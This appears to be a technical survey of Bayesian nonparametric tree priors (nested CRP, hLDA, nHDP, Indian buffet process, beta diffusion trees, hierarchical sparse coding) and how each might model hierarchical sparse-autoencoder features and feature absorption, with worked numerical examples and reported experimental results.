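4. For each word, draw a level $z$ from $\theta_d$, then draw the word from the topic at that level of the path.

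The parameter $m$ is the average fraction broken off the stick at each step, and $\pi$ controls how close each document's fractions are to that average. With $m = 0.5$, a typical document draws half of its words from the root, a quarter from the second level, an eighth from the third, and so on.

Only the words are visible, so inference has to recover the paths, the levels and the topics. The tree consists of the nodes on at least one document's path.

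### Why general words collect near the root

General words collect at the root even though none of these four steps sends them there. Every path includes the root and the level weights favour early levels, so the root topic has to supply a large share of the words in every document. It can do this well only with words that are common to all the documents. Each second-level topic supplies words to the smaller group of documents whose paths include it, and topics further down supply words to even smaller groups.

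A small example shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose half the words in every paper are "the", and the other half are "query" in database papers and "neuron" in neuroscience papers. The tree has a root and two children, and each document takes half its words from each level. If the root topic contains only "the" and each child contains only its special word, each word in a paper has probability 0.5. If instead the root topic blends all three words in their overall proportions, and each child splits its probability equally between "the" and its special word, the probability of "the" is still 0.5, but that of "query" in a database paper falls to 0.375. A database paper of 100 words contains "query" 50 times, so the whole paper becomes nearly two million times less probable.

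A document could avoid this penalty by giving the root no weight and taking every word from the root's child, whose half-and-half topic fits perfectly well. The likelihood alone can't exclude this arrangement, just as reconstruction error couldn't distinguish between the two dictionaries for commas, so the prior has to discourage it. When $\pi$ is large, a document that gives the root no weight is very improbable. Each child would also have to include "the" separately, which lowers the probability further. So hLDA discourages something much like absorption, mainly through the level weights.

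For the same reason, an inner node in hLDA holds the vocabulary that its documents share rather than a summary of its children, as Blei and colleagues stress. In the trees they found, a node's most probable words differ from its children's. Ordinary hierarchical clustering merges similar items step by step, and each inner node averages everything below it, so "the" would rank high at every node. The hLDA tree is instead like the dictionary in which $p$ stands for "punctuation mark" and $c$ holds only what a comma adds.

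### Recovering the tree by Gibbs sampling

No formula gives the posterior over trees, so Blei and colleagues approximate it with Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with an assignment of paths and levels, then redraws one path or level at a time from its probability distribution given all the others. After many rounds, it visits assignments roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Their "collapsed" sampler integrates out the topics and level weights exactly and samples only the documents' paths and the words' levels.

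To redraw a path, the sampler removes the document from the tree and scores every place where it could go back:

$$p(c_d \mid \text{rest}) \propto \underbrace{p(c_d \mid c_{-d}, \gamma)}_{\text{nCRP prior}} \; \underbrace{p(w_d \mid c, w_{-d}, z, \eta)}_{\text{fit of the words}}.$$

Here $c_{-d}$ and $w_{-d}$ are the paths and words of the other documents. In the example above, the prior odds are 0.38 to 0.15 in favour of football over surgery. If the document's words are 20 times as probable on the surgery path, the posterior odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of surgery. The sampler draws the whole path at once because the choices available at each level depend on the choice made at the level above.

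The second factor comes from counting. If a topic has already produced $n$ words, $n_w$ of them equal to $w$, the next word it produces is $w$ with probability

$$\frac{n_w + \eta}{n + V\eta},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities over the document's words, and updating the counts after each one, gives the fit. A new node starts with zero counts, so its first word has probability $1/V$ whatever the word is.

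With the path in place, the sampler redraws the level of each word. Let $N_k$ be the number of the document's other words at level $k$, with $N_{\geq k}$ and $N_{>k}$ defined similarly. The weight of level $k$, as the journal version of the paper (2010) gives it, is

$$\frac{m\pi + N_k}{\pi + N_{\geq k}} \prod_{j<k} \frac{(1-m)\pi + N_{>j}}{\pi + N_{\geq j}}.$$

The sampler multiplies this by the word's probability under the topic at that level. (The preprint swaps $m$ and $1-m$ in this formula.) It will usually assign "the" to the root, where that word's count is very high, and "goalkeeper" to a sport topic.

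Blei and colleagues ran the sampler for 10,000 rounds on a collection of computer science abstracts, discarded the first 2,000, and reported the single most probable state it visited. This gives people one tree to inspect but doesn't show how probable other trees are under the posterior. The sampler can also get stuck around a mediocre tree, so in the 2003 experiments the researchers restarted it 25 times and kept the best run.

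### Trees that were known in advance

To test whether the method finds the right tree, Blei and colleagues' 2003 paper generated 50 collections of documents from each of five known three-level trees. Each collection had 100 documents of 1,000 words each, with a vocabulary of 100 terms.

| Leaves under each second-level node | Exactly right | One leaf wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5 | 70% | 14% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 48% | 30% |
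| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 52% | 36% |
| 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 30% | 40% |
| 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 50% | 22% |

The sampler recovered the exact tree only about half the time, although no tree was wrong by more than three nodes. Even this result came under conditions close to a best case, because the data came from hLDA itself, the researchers gave the sampler the true value of $\eta$, and the trees had fewer than 30 leaves.

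Blei and colleagues got better results in a later simulation, where they drew ten collections of 100 documents of 250 words each and recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. One of the two errors was a single document on the wrong path. In the other, the sampler found a tree with a higher posterior probability than the true one, so a better search would not have helped, though more data might have. They used a very small $\eta$ of 0.005, which makes topics concentrate on a few words and differ sharply from one another. They warn that trees are harder to identify when topics resemble each other or words have several meanings. Neural network features probably resemble this harder case, because their directions overlap.

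The 2003 paper also tested whether the CRP finds the right number of topics without a tree. Across 210 simulated collections with 5 to 25 true topics, the CRP's estimates were more accurate than those from Bayes factors, a standard way to compare models of different sizes. The CRP was also much faster, because Bayes factors need a separate run for each candidate number of topics.

### Scientific abstracts

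The best-known hLDA tree comes from 536 abstracts published in the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, between 1987 and 2004. Blei and colleagues dropped rare terms, which left 68,000 words from a vocabulary of 1,539. They gave the algorithm no titles, keywords or author names, and limited the tree to three levels. The sampler found 25 topics. The root topic held function words such as "the" and "of". Topics on the second level corresponded roughly to databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third level divided these further, for example separating verification from queuing within networking.

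They also fitted 1,272 psychology abstracts, which gave 52 topics, and 12,913 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which gave 56. In the psychology tree, the root again collected function words, with behavioural, social and cognitive psychology below it. Nobody had scored these trees against a reference, so they show little more than that the method gives sensible-looking results.

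The held-out comparison is more rigorous. Blei and colleagues split the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts into five parts, fitted hLDA and LDA to four at a time, and measured the probability each model gave to the fifth. Here they removed the limit on depth and inferred the hyperparameters $\gamma$, $\eta$, $m$ and $\pi$ instead of fixing them. LDA needs a fixed number of topics, so they tried a range around the number of topics in the hLDA trees. hLDA predicted the held-out abstracts significantly better than LDA at every number in that range.

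That result supports the hierarchy, because the tree restricts each document to a single path, which could easily have made prediction worse. But the range was centred on the size hLDA inferred, and the researchers expected LDA to predict better with enough topics, because an LDA document can combine any topics. They also estimated the held-out probabilities with a harmonic mean, which statisticians have since found unreliable.

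### Which settings shape the tree

Four numbers influence the tree that hLDA finds:

| Setting | Meaning | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | How readily paths branch off | More nodes |
| $\eta$ | How widely a topic spreads over the vocabulary | Fewer nodes |
| $m$ | Average share taken at each level | More words from topics near the root |
| $\pi$ | How strictly documents keep to that share | Similar level weights in every document |

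Under the CRP prior, the root of a tree for 536 documents has about 7 children on average when $\gamma = 1$ and fewer than 2 when $\gamma = 0.1$.

A smaller $\eta$ makes new nodes more likely, as the counting formula shows. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and an existing topic has produced 100, none of them "goalkeeper". With $\eta = 0.01$, the topic gives "goalkeeper" a probability of 1 in 11,000, while a new node gives it 1 in 1,000. Each unfamiliar word in a document therefore favors a new node by a factor of 11. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities are 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 1,000, so an unfamiliar word barely favors a new node.

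Suppose a document has $m = 0.5$, and its other words include one at the root, three at the second level and six at the third. With $\pi = 100$, the next word has weights of 0.46, 0.26 and 0.15 for the three levels, so the prior largely outweighs the document's own words. With $\pi = 1$, the weights are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.52. Blei and colleagues report that a larger $\pi$ leads to more interpretable trees, and they used $\pi = 100$ for the trees of abstracts.

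In their experiments, these choices greatly changed the number of topics. The *Journal of the ACM* tree had 25 topics with hand-set hyperparameters and three levels. When they inferred the hyperparameters and allowed any depth, the most probable number of topics for the same journal was about 140. For the PNAS abstracts, they lowered $\gamma$ to keep the tree to a reasonable size, which may be why that tree has only four more topics than the psychology tree, even though the collection is ten times larger.

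Blei and colleagues suggest that analysts exploring a collection try various hyperparameter settings until the tree suits their purpose. For prediction, they recommend putting priors on the hyperparameters and inferring them along with everything else, which makes the results depend less on the analyst's choices. The second approach is the better choice for someone who wants to replace a hand-chosen prefix distribution, because adjusting $\gamma$ until the tree looks right is still choosing by hand.

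### Letting each word take its own path

The most serious problem with hLDA is that it restricts each document to a single path through the tree. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a news story about an injured athlete and a journal article on a type of sports injury. Both need words from sport and from medicine, and neither subject is a branch of the other. An nCRP has to put medical terms somewhere below sport for the news story, sporting terms below medicine for the journal article, and medicine without sport in a branch of its own. The tree ends up with several copies of the same topics, and each copy has less data to learn from. The single path also limits a document to three topics in a three-level tree.

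The developers of hLDA had already suggested that documents could mix several paths. If each word simply followed the nCRP independently, every document would have the same distribution over paths. Paisley and colleagues' nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) avoids this by giving each document its own version of a shared tree. All documents have the same nodes and topics, but each has its own branch probabilities. At every node, these come from a Dirichlet process centred on the shared probabilities, with concentration $\beta$. A word starts at the top and, at each node, either stops and takes that node's topic or moves on to a child.

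Suppose the news story has branch probabilities of 0.6 for sport and 0.4 for medicine, 90% of the words that continue below medicine go to surgery, and a word stops at any node with probability 0.5. A word comes from the general sport topic with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and from the surgery topic with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.09$. The document draws on both subjects without a node for "sports medicine". When $\beta$ is small, most words in a document take the same path, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the model becomes the nCRP.

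Paisley and colleagues compared the two priors on abstracts from the same three journals, using five-fold cross-validation. They fitted the nHDP by variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimization by finding the simple distribution closest to the posterior. The table shows the average log probability of a held-out word, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Collection | Abstracts | nHDP, variational | nCRP, variational | nCRP, Gibbs |
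|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | −5.405 | −5.433 | −5.392 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | −5.674 | −5.843 | −5.783 |
| PNAS | 5,000 | −6.304 | −6.574 | −6.496 |

The two variational columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same kind of inference. The nHDP scores higher than the nCRP on all three collections. The difference grows from almost nothing on the smallest to 0.27 on the largest, where the nHDP assigns a typical held-out word about 31% more probability. Gibbs sampling narrows the gap and puts the nCRP slightly ahead on the smallest collection. The larger collections also have longer abstracts, so the nHDP's growing advantage may come from document length as well as the number of documents. On newspaper articles, which are longer still, a typical document used about 12 topics.

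Paisley and colleagues also varied the settings of the nHDP on a large collection of *Wikipedia* pages. The parameters that apply to the whole tree hardly affected the results, because the large amount of data overwhelmed the prior. The parameters that apply to each document mattered more, since only that document's words can outweigh them, but the model was still fairly robust to them within the range tried. SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so a tree prior for activations might behave the same way. In that case, the prior on each token's features would need to be chosen more carefully than the prior on the tree.

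### Letting data stop at any node

In the nCRP, paths are infinitely long and a separate distribution decides each word's depth. Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan (2010), in *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data*, changed this so that an item travels down the tree and stops at a node, which can be an inner node. They wanted a founding scientific paper to be able to sit above the specialised papers that followed it.

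Their construction uses two sets of sticks. One decides how much of the probability that reaches a node stays there, and the other divides the rest among the node's children. In the equivalent restaurant-style scheme, an item that reaches a node stops there with probability

$$\frac{N_{\text{here}} + 1}{N_{\text{here}} + N_{\text{below}} + \alpha + 1},$$

where $N_{\text{here}}$ earlier items stopped at the node, $N_{\text{below}}$ passed through it, and $\alpha$ is a parameter that can shrink with depth. If one of three earlier items stopped and $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 2/5. An item that doesn't stop picks a child by the CRP rule, counting only the earlier items that also went further.

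This is attractive for features because a token with an unusual punctuation mark could stop at "punctuation mark" without needing a new child node. In hLDA, a document combines the topics along its path, so a child doesn't have to store its parent's contribution. Adams and colleagues instead generate each child's parameters as a noisy copy of its parent's, and an item's data depends only on the node where it stops. If the items were activations, the "comma" node would sit near $p + c$ and the "period" node would also contain $p$. This is the split dictionary from the punctuation example, plus a record of which features share a parent.

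In one of their experiments, the researchers fitted a tree to 256 binary features that a deep network had computed for each of 50,000 small colour images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. Broad differences in colour appeared near the top of the tree, and differences in texture and shape appeared lower down. This is an early use of a nonparametric tree prior on a network's internal codes, but the researchers judged the tree by eye and didn't compare it with the dataset's labels.

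The experiment measured prediction on 1,740 papers from a machine learning conference, using ten random splits. In the tree model, each paper belonged to one node, and each node had its own mixture of a shared set of topics. The best tree model beat the best LDA model on all ten splits. As with hLDA, the advantage appeared when the number of topics was small. With more topics, the tree's constraints seemed to hinder prediction.

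### The nCRP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite the nCRP, mostly as background. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) gives hLDA as an example of the standard probabilistic approach to topic hierarchies, but favours a method based on matrix factorization. *CobwebTM* (2026) places hLDA among the early Bayesian approaches, which were followed by methods that cluster text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) and by neural topic models. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026) lists the nCRP as an earlier prior. Its own model is hierarchical in that it shares parameters, so each section's topic weights are pulled towards those of the document.

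Close relatives of the nCRP are still used in biology. Integrating out the random weights of a nested Dirichlet process gives an nCRP, much as doing so for an ordinary Dirichlet process gives a CRP. *Nested Atoms Model with Application to Clustering Big Population-Scale Single-Cell Data* (2026) builds on this family to analyse gene activity in many cells from each of many people.

Recent projects that combine topic models with language models use methods other than the nCRP. Haschka and Bakarji (2025), in *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora*, build a tree from regions where a language model's document embeddings are densely packed. Their method is simpler than an nCRP, but it has no prior or posterior over trees, so it can't measure how certain a branch is. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a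 Large Corpus*, have a language model answer set questions about documents and then model the answers together with the words. They compare their method to the hierarchical Dirichlet process, and their topics form a flat list. Both projects use the language model to produce data about documents, and neither puts an nCRP prior on the model's activations at individual tokens.

### One path is too few for a token

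If we ignore the words, the nCRP is a prior over nested clusterings. Each item belongs to one cluster at the second level, one smaller cluster inside it at the third, and so on. This describes a short abstract reasonably well but a token poorly, because a token has many unrelated features at once. For example, a comma in a French legal contract is a punctuation mark, part of a French text and part of a contract.

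Suppose tokens vary in three independent properties, such as type, language and genre, with ten possibilities each. Three separate branches, one per property, can describe all the tokens with 30 features. A tree that gives each token a single path has to nest the properties, which takes $10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$ nodes below the root. If the order is type, language, genre, the tree has ten separate nodes for "French" and a hundred for "contract". All six possible orders fit the data equally well, so the sampler could settle on any of them.

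The nHDP solves this problem for documents because each of a document's many words can follow its own path through the tree. If we treat a token as the document, its activation is a single vector, with no separate words to assign to different paths. If we instead treat a passage as the document and its tokens as the words, each token still ends up at one node.

Topic weights also have to add up to 1, so a document with a larger share of sport has a smaller share of everything else. Features in an activation have no such limit, so the "comma" feature can be strong without weakening the "French" feature. A prior for activations therefore has to let a single vector use several branches at once, each at its own strength.

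## Which priors let one input carry several features from a tree?

The Indian buffet process (IBP) lets each token have any number of features, each at its own strength, but treats the features as unrelated. Several models add a tree to it. The beta diffusion tree is the closest fit for activations, because it infers a tree over the features themselves and has a setting that enforces the parent constraint. Other models with similar names put the tree over the data items, or use it only to make related features point in similar directions.

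### Dishes instead of tables

Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani designed the IBP as a prior over binary tables with one row per item and one column per feature. Customers (the items) walk along a buffet with infinitely many dishes (the features). The first customer takes a Poisson($\alpha$) number of dishes. Customer $i$ takes each previously tried dish $k$ with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson($\alpha/i$) number of new dishes. A customer can therefore take many dishes, whereas each customer in the CRP sits at only one table.

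Here is a possible result for four tokens:

| Token | Punctuation | Comma | French | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, comma in a French text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, question mark in an English text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, noun in a French text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, comma in an English text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the fourth token arrives, two earlier tokens have "punctuation", one has "comma", two have "French" and one has "noun". The fourth token therefore gets these features with probabilities 2/4, 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. With $\alpha = 2$, it also gets an average of 0.5 new features.

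Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon (2017), in *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis*, give the probability of a whole table with $N$ items and $K$ features:

$$P(Z) = \frac{\alpha^K e^{-\alpha H_N}}{\prod_h K_h!} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(N-m_k)!\,(m_k-1)!}{N!}.$$

Here $H_N = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, and $K_h$ is the number of columns with the pattern $h$ of ones and zeros. For the table above, the probability is about 0.000036. Apart from the correction for identical columns, the formula depends only on the column totals, so the tokens are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability.

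The formula also ignores which features occur together. In the table, every comma is a punctuation mark. Suppose we move the 1 in the comma column from the first token to the third, which is a noun. The column totals stay the same, so the new table has the same probability.

### Stick-breaking and the beta process

The IBP has its own version of stick-breaking, which Gupta, Phung and Venkatesh (2012), in *A Slice Sampler for Restricted Hierarchical Beta Process*, use for computation:

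$$u_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, 1), \qquad \mu_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} u_j.$$

The feature weights come from repeatedly shortening a stick of length 1. The first step keeps a random fraction $u_1$ of the stick, the second keeps a fraction $u_2$ of what is left, and so on. The weight $\mu_k$ is the length left after step $k$. If the first three fractions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, the weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Each token then gets feature $k$ with probability $\mu_k$, drawn independently for each feature.

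In the CRP's version, the weights are the pieces broken off and add up to 1, whereas IBP weights are separate probabilities that add up to $\alpha$ on average. IBP weights always decrease, so they order the features from common to rare. A parent is at least as common as its child, so this order fits any tree in which parents come first. But like the order of a Matryoshka dictionary, it doesn't show which parent a child belongs to.

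The infinite list of features and their weights is a draw from a beta process. Romain Thibaux and Michael Jordan showed that the beta process underlies the IBP, much as the Dirichlet process underlies the CRP.

### A factor model for activations

To turn binary tables into activations, we can give each feature a direction and each token a strength for every feature:

$$x = D(z \odot s) + \varepsilon.$$

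The columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is the token's row of the table, $s$ holds the strengths, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. This is an SAE decoder in which each latent value is split into a switch and a strength.

The published versions need changes before they suit SAE features. Elvira and colleagues require the directions to be perpendicular, which limits the number of features to the number of dimensions and so excludes superposition. Gupta and colleagues drop that requirement, but their model for real-valued data uses Gaussian strengths, which can be negative. *Posterior Distributions for Hierarchical Spike and Slab Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2021) describes a more general family in which an entry is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from any distribution the analyst chooses, which could be one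 that allows only positive strengths.

A bigger problem is that the IBP favours absorption. Take 100 tokens, of which 10 are punctuation marks and 4 of those are commas. If the dictionary contains the directions $p$ for "punctuation mark" and $c$ for what a comma adds, the punctuation column has ten 1s. If the comma feature has absorbed $p$, the punctuation column has only six, because it no longer marks the commas. The comma column has four 1s in both cases, and if the strengths don't vary, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The formula makes the table with absorption about 24,000 times as probable, because there are far fewer ways to pick 6 tokens out of 100 than to pick 10. The IBP therefore has much the same fault as the L1 penalty, even though it is nonparametric.

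The IBP also has a low expected total number of features, $\alpha H_N$. Setting $\alpha = 40$ matches the average number of active latents per token in the main Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, but the expected total over the same 500 million tokens is then only about 820 features, compared with that SAE's 65,536 latents. Enough data can override this prior, but a two-parameter version is a better starting point. *Learning the Structure of Deep Sparse Graphical Models* (Adams, Wallach and Ghahramani, 2010) uses this version. Customer $i$ takes each existing dish $k$ with probability $m_k/(i+\beta-1)$ and tries a Poisson number of new dishes with mean $\alpha\beta/(i+\beta-1)$. Setting $\beta$ to 107 raises the expected total to about 66,000 features and keeps the average at 40 per token.

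### What "hierarchical IBP" means

The hierarchical IBP sounds like the solution, but, like the hierarchical Dirichlet process, it is hierarchical only in the way that groups of data share parameters. It rests on the hierarchical beta process, which Thibaux and Jordan introduced. Each feature has a shared weight $\mu_k$, and group $j$ has its own probability for that feature,

$$\pi_{jk} \sim \text{Beta}\big(c_j\mu_k,\; c_j(1-\mu_k)\big),$$

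where a larger $c_j$ keeps the group closer to the shared weight. Suppose "comma" has a shared weight of 0.04. With $c_j = 10$, the groups' probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so commas could be almost absent from one group and common in another. With $c_j = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation is only 0.006.

In James and colleagues' example, the groups are types of document. Gupta and colleagues applied a restricted version to conference papers and to photographs of animals, with one set of directions for all the groups. They report that modelling the groups together helped in both cases. On the papers, their model for word counts also predicted better than a mixture based on the hierarchical Dirichlet process. Posterior calculations are hard in general, because the second layer hides counts that an ordinary IBP would reveal. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical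 Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2024) derives tractable formulas for entries that are Poisson counts.

These models could still be useful for activations, and text domains are the easiest case. Activations from one layer lie in the same space for every domain, so the domains can share a dictionary, and the posterior would show which features belong mainly to one domain. Neighbouring layers could also share a dictionary if features keep roughly the same directions from one layer to the next. Different models have different activation spaces, so each would need its own directions, and researchers would first have to work out which features correspond across models.

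### The beta diffusion tree

Heaukulani, Knowles and Ghahramani (2014), in *Beta diffusion trees and hierarchical feature allocations*, use a tree to make the columns of the table depend on one another. Each item is a particle that starts at the root at time 0 and travels until time 1, where "time" is only a measure of depth in the tree. On the way, a particle can do two things:

- **Replicate:** one copy continues along the original path and another leaves on a side branch.
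- **Stop:** the particle goes no further.

Each branch that particles follow to time 1 ends in a leaf, and each leaf is a feature. An item has a feature if at least one of its copies reaches that leaf.

The first item replicates at rate $\lambda_r$ and stops at rate $\lambda_s$. On a stretch of path that $m$ particles have already travelled, a later particle creates new branch points and stop points at the lower rates

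$$\frac{\theta_r}{\theta_r + m}\lambda_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\theta_s}{\theta_s + m}\lambda_s.$$

A particle can also replicate at a point where $n_r$ earlier particles did, with probability $n_r/(\theta_r+m)$, or stop at a point where $n_s$ stopped, with probability $n_s/(\theta_s+m)$. Popular branches therefore attract more items, as popular dishes do in the Indian buffet process.

Suppose $\theta_r = \theta_s = 1$ and there are three items. Item 1 travels straight to a leaf. Item 2 follows the same path and replicates. Its original copy stops soon afterwards, and its other copy reaches a new leaf. One of the two earlier particles replicated at the branch point, so item 3 replicates there with probability 1/3. Its original copy then passes the stop point with probability 2/3. If both copies reach the end, item 3 shares one feature with item 1 and another with item 2. An nCRP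 could not produce this result because it gives each item a single path.

Heaukulani and colleagues prove that the order of the items doesn't affect the probability of a tree and that a finite number of items always produces a finite number of leaves. The replication rate $\lambda_r$ has the most influence on the expected number of leaves.

### Enforcing the parent constraint

With stopping allowed, one copy of an item can stop on the parent's path after another copy has left for the child's branch, so the item has "comma" without "punctuation mark". Setting $\lambda_s = 0$ prevents this. Every particle then reaches the end of its path, so the items on a side branch are always a subset of the items on the path it branched from. One leaf contains every item, like the always-present root in the artificial data that Bussmann and colleagues used. "Punctuation mark" can branch off from the root's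 path, and "comma" from the path of "punctuation mark". Heaukulani and colleagues suggest this setting for shopping baskets, where toiletries are also household goods, but did not test it.

The setting also removes most of the advantage of absorption. For the same 100 tokens, with $\theta_r = 1$ and $\lambda_r = 1$ and ignoring the directions for now, the absorbed arrangement is about 3.4 times as probable as the correct one after averaging over the possible branch times, compared with 24,000 times under the IBP. Without absorption, "comma" branches off from "punctuation mark", so the 4 commas are selected from 10 tokens. With absorption, the two features share no tokens, so both must branch off from the root's path, and the 4 commas are selected from all 100 tokens. This almost cancels the gain in probability from the shorter punctuation column. Modest evidence from the activations could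 outweigh the remaining factor of 3.4, for example if the strengths of $p$ and $c$ vary separately from one comma to another.

To set the feature directions, Heaukulani and colleagues let each particle drift randomly through space as it travels and use the position of each leaf as that feature's direction. Features that separate late therefore point in similar directions. If "comma" leaves the path of "punctuation mark" at time 0.7, the prior correlation between their coordinates is 0.7. But a comma token has both features and the model adds their directions together, so the comma direction should contain only $c$, which is perpendicular to $p$ in the example. This prior would instead favor a comma direction that also contains $p$, which would then be counted twice. The tree doesn't depend on how the particles drift, so one could keep the tree and give the directions independent priors.

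### How well the beta diffusion tree works

Heaukulani and colleagues infer the tree by proposing random changes and accepting or rejecting each one, which is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The main move works as follows:

1. Choose a subtree, with a probability proportional to the number of particles that entered it.
2. Choose one of those particles and remove it and its copies from the subtree.
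3. Send it down the subtree again according to the prior, given the paths of all the other particles.
4. Accept or reject the new tree, depending mainly on how well it fits the data.

Other moves add or remove branch points and stop points, or reverse what a particle did at one of them. Each round makes at least four proposals per item, and each proposal requires inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features. The researchers also used a shortcut that prunes unpopular branches, but they advise turning it off after the early rounds because it distorts the posterior.

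They tested the model on three small datasets by hiding 10% of the entries and measuring how well it predicted them, repeating the test with ten different choices of hidden entries. They compared it with an ordinary IBP and with two versions in which features are correlated but form no tree. The beta diffusion tree had the highest median score on all three datasets. The last column shows the p-value for its difference from the runner-up, one of the correlated versions.

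| Dataset | Items | Measurements per item | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in *E. coli* | 100 genes | 24 | 0.005 |
| United Nations development statistics | 161 countries | 15 | 0.0002 |
| Household survey in India | 400 households | 15 | 0.008 |

The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the ten training sets for each dataset overlap heavily. The rival models also did not relate the features' directions to one another, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tree over features. On the Indian data, the model found only two features in every test, which leaves almost no hierarchy to discover.

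The United Nations data gives better evidence of a hierarchy. Many highly developed countries had one feature, a smaller set of them also had a second, and an even smaller set had a third. Among less developed countries, one feature was broader than another, but many countries had only the narrower one. The researchers had allowed stopping, so the model did not force features to nest, and the nesting therefore came from the data. However, they were describing a single tree, the most probable one in their sample.

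### Trees over items, directions and layers

The phylogenetic IBP has a tree over the items. Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012) designed it in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* for data where the relationships between items are known, as in a family tree. Each feature starts switched off at the root and can switch on anywhere along a branch, and every item below that point then has it. Suppose 20% of items have a feature, and two items share the first 90% of their path from the root. If one has the feature, the other has it with probability 0.91, compared with 0.2 under an ordinary IBP with the same feature frequency.

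Miller and colleagues simulated people choosing which of nine politicians, athletes and film stars to spend time with. With the correct tree, the model predicted choices better than the IBP until there were 1,000 observations per pair, when the two performed about equally. A tree with the right groups but the wrong branch lengths also helped. *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (Chen, Gao and Zhao, 2013) applied the model to cancer genomics, where samples are related in known ways.

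For activations, such a tree could describe which tokens belong to the same sentence or document, but the features would remain independent of one another. Swapping rows and columns so that the tree connects features doesn't help either, because a token that switched on at an inner node would have every feature below it. A single punctuation token, for example, would have the comma, period and question mark features at the same time.

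*The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009) does put a tree over features, which it calls "factors". Its prior over binary trees is Kingman's coalescent, which starts with every factor on its own and merges randomly chosen pairs until one group remains. As in the beta diffusion tree, factors that are close in the tree have similar directions. An IBP decides which genes each factor affects. Applied to activations, it would decide which coordinates each feature's direction uses, and every token would use every feature. SAEs instead need few features per token.

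On artificial data with 50 genes and 8 factors, Rai and Daumé recovered the right number of factors and almost all of the links to genes. On breast cancer data with 226 genes, they predicted two yes-or-no properties of each sample, with an error rate of 14.6% with the tree, 15.8% without it and 17.5% for ordinary logistic regression. The tree only affected the directions. They left open whether the IBP itself could be made hierarchical, and the beta diffusion tree later did this.

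The cascading IBP of Adams and colleagues builds a layered network by treating the dishes of one buffet as the customers of the next. If the first buffet's customers are pixels, its dishes are hidden units connected to the pixels, the next buffet's dishes are units connected to those units, and so on. The process always ends, because wide layers tend to produce much narrower ones. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, a layer of 1,000 units has about 22 units above it on average, and a layer of 22 has about 11.

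Adams and colleagues trained these networks on small sets of images and had them fill in the missing bottom halves of new ones. Typical networks had three hidden layers, with about 120, 100 and 70 units for handwritten digits and 260, 120 and 35 for video frames of one person's face. The priors on the IBP settings were the same each time, so the data determined both depth and width. But these networks are not trees, because a unit can have several parents, and they don't require a unit's parents to be active when it is.

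| Model | What the structure connects | What a link means | Can an inner node be a feature? | Are items exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta diffusion tree | Features | Features occur together, with a parent constraint if $\lambda_s = 0$ | No, but a parent can have its own leaf | Yes |
| Phylogenetic IBP | Items | Related items share features | No | No |
| Infinite hierarchical factor regression | Features | Features have similar directions | No | Yes |
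| Cascading IBP | Layers of units | An upper unit influences a lower one | Yes | Yes |

### Enforcing a tree with a penalty

One can also enforce the parent constraint without sampling trees at all. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, start from a tree that someone has chosen in advance, with a dictionary direction at every node, including the inner ones. They replace the L1 penalty with

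$$\Omega(z) = \sum_v \omega_v \,\big\|z_{v \text{ and its descendants}}\big\|,$$

where $\omega_v$ is a positive weight and the bars stand for the length of the vector (or, in another version, its largest entry). Each term covers a node and everything below it. The penalty tends to set whole terms to zero, which removes complete subtrees, so a child normally disappears whenever its parent does.

On a comma, absorption increases this penalty, whereas it reduces the L1 penalty. Suppose "comma" is below "punctuation mark" in the tree and both weights are 1. Without absorption, both latents have the value 1, and the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} + 1 = 2.41$. With absorption, only the comma latent is active, at $\sqrt{2}$, and it counts once in its own term and once in its parent's, for a total of 2.83. The L1 penalty is 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it.

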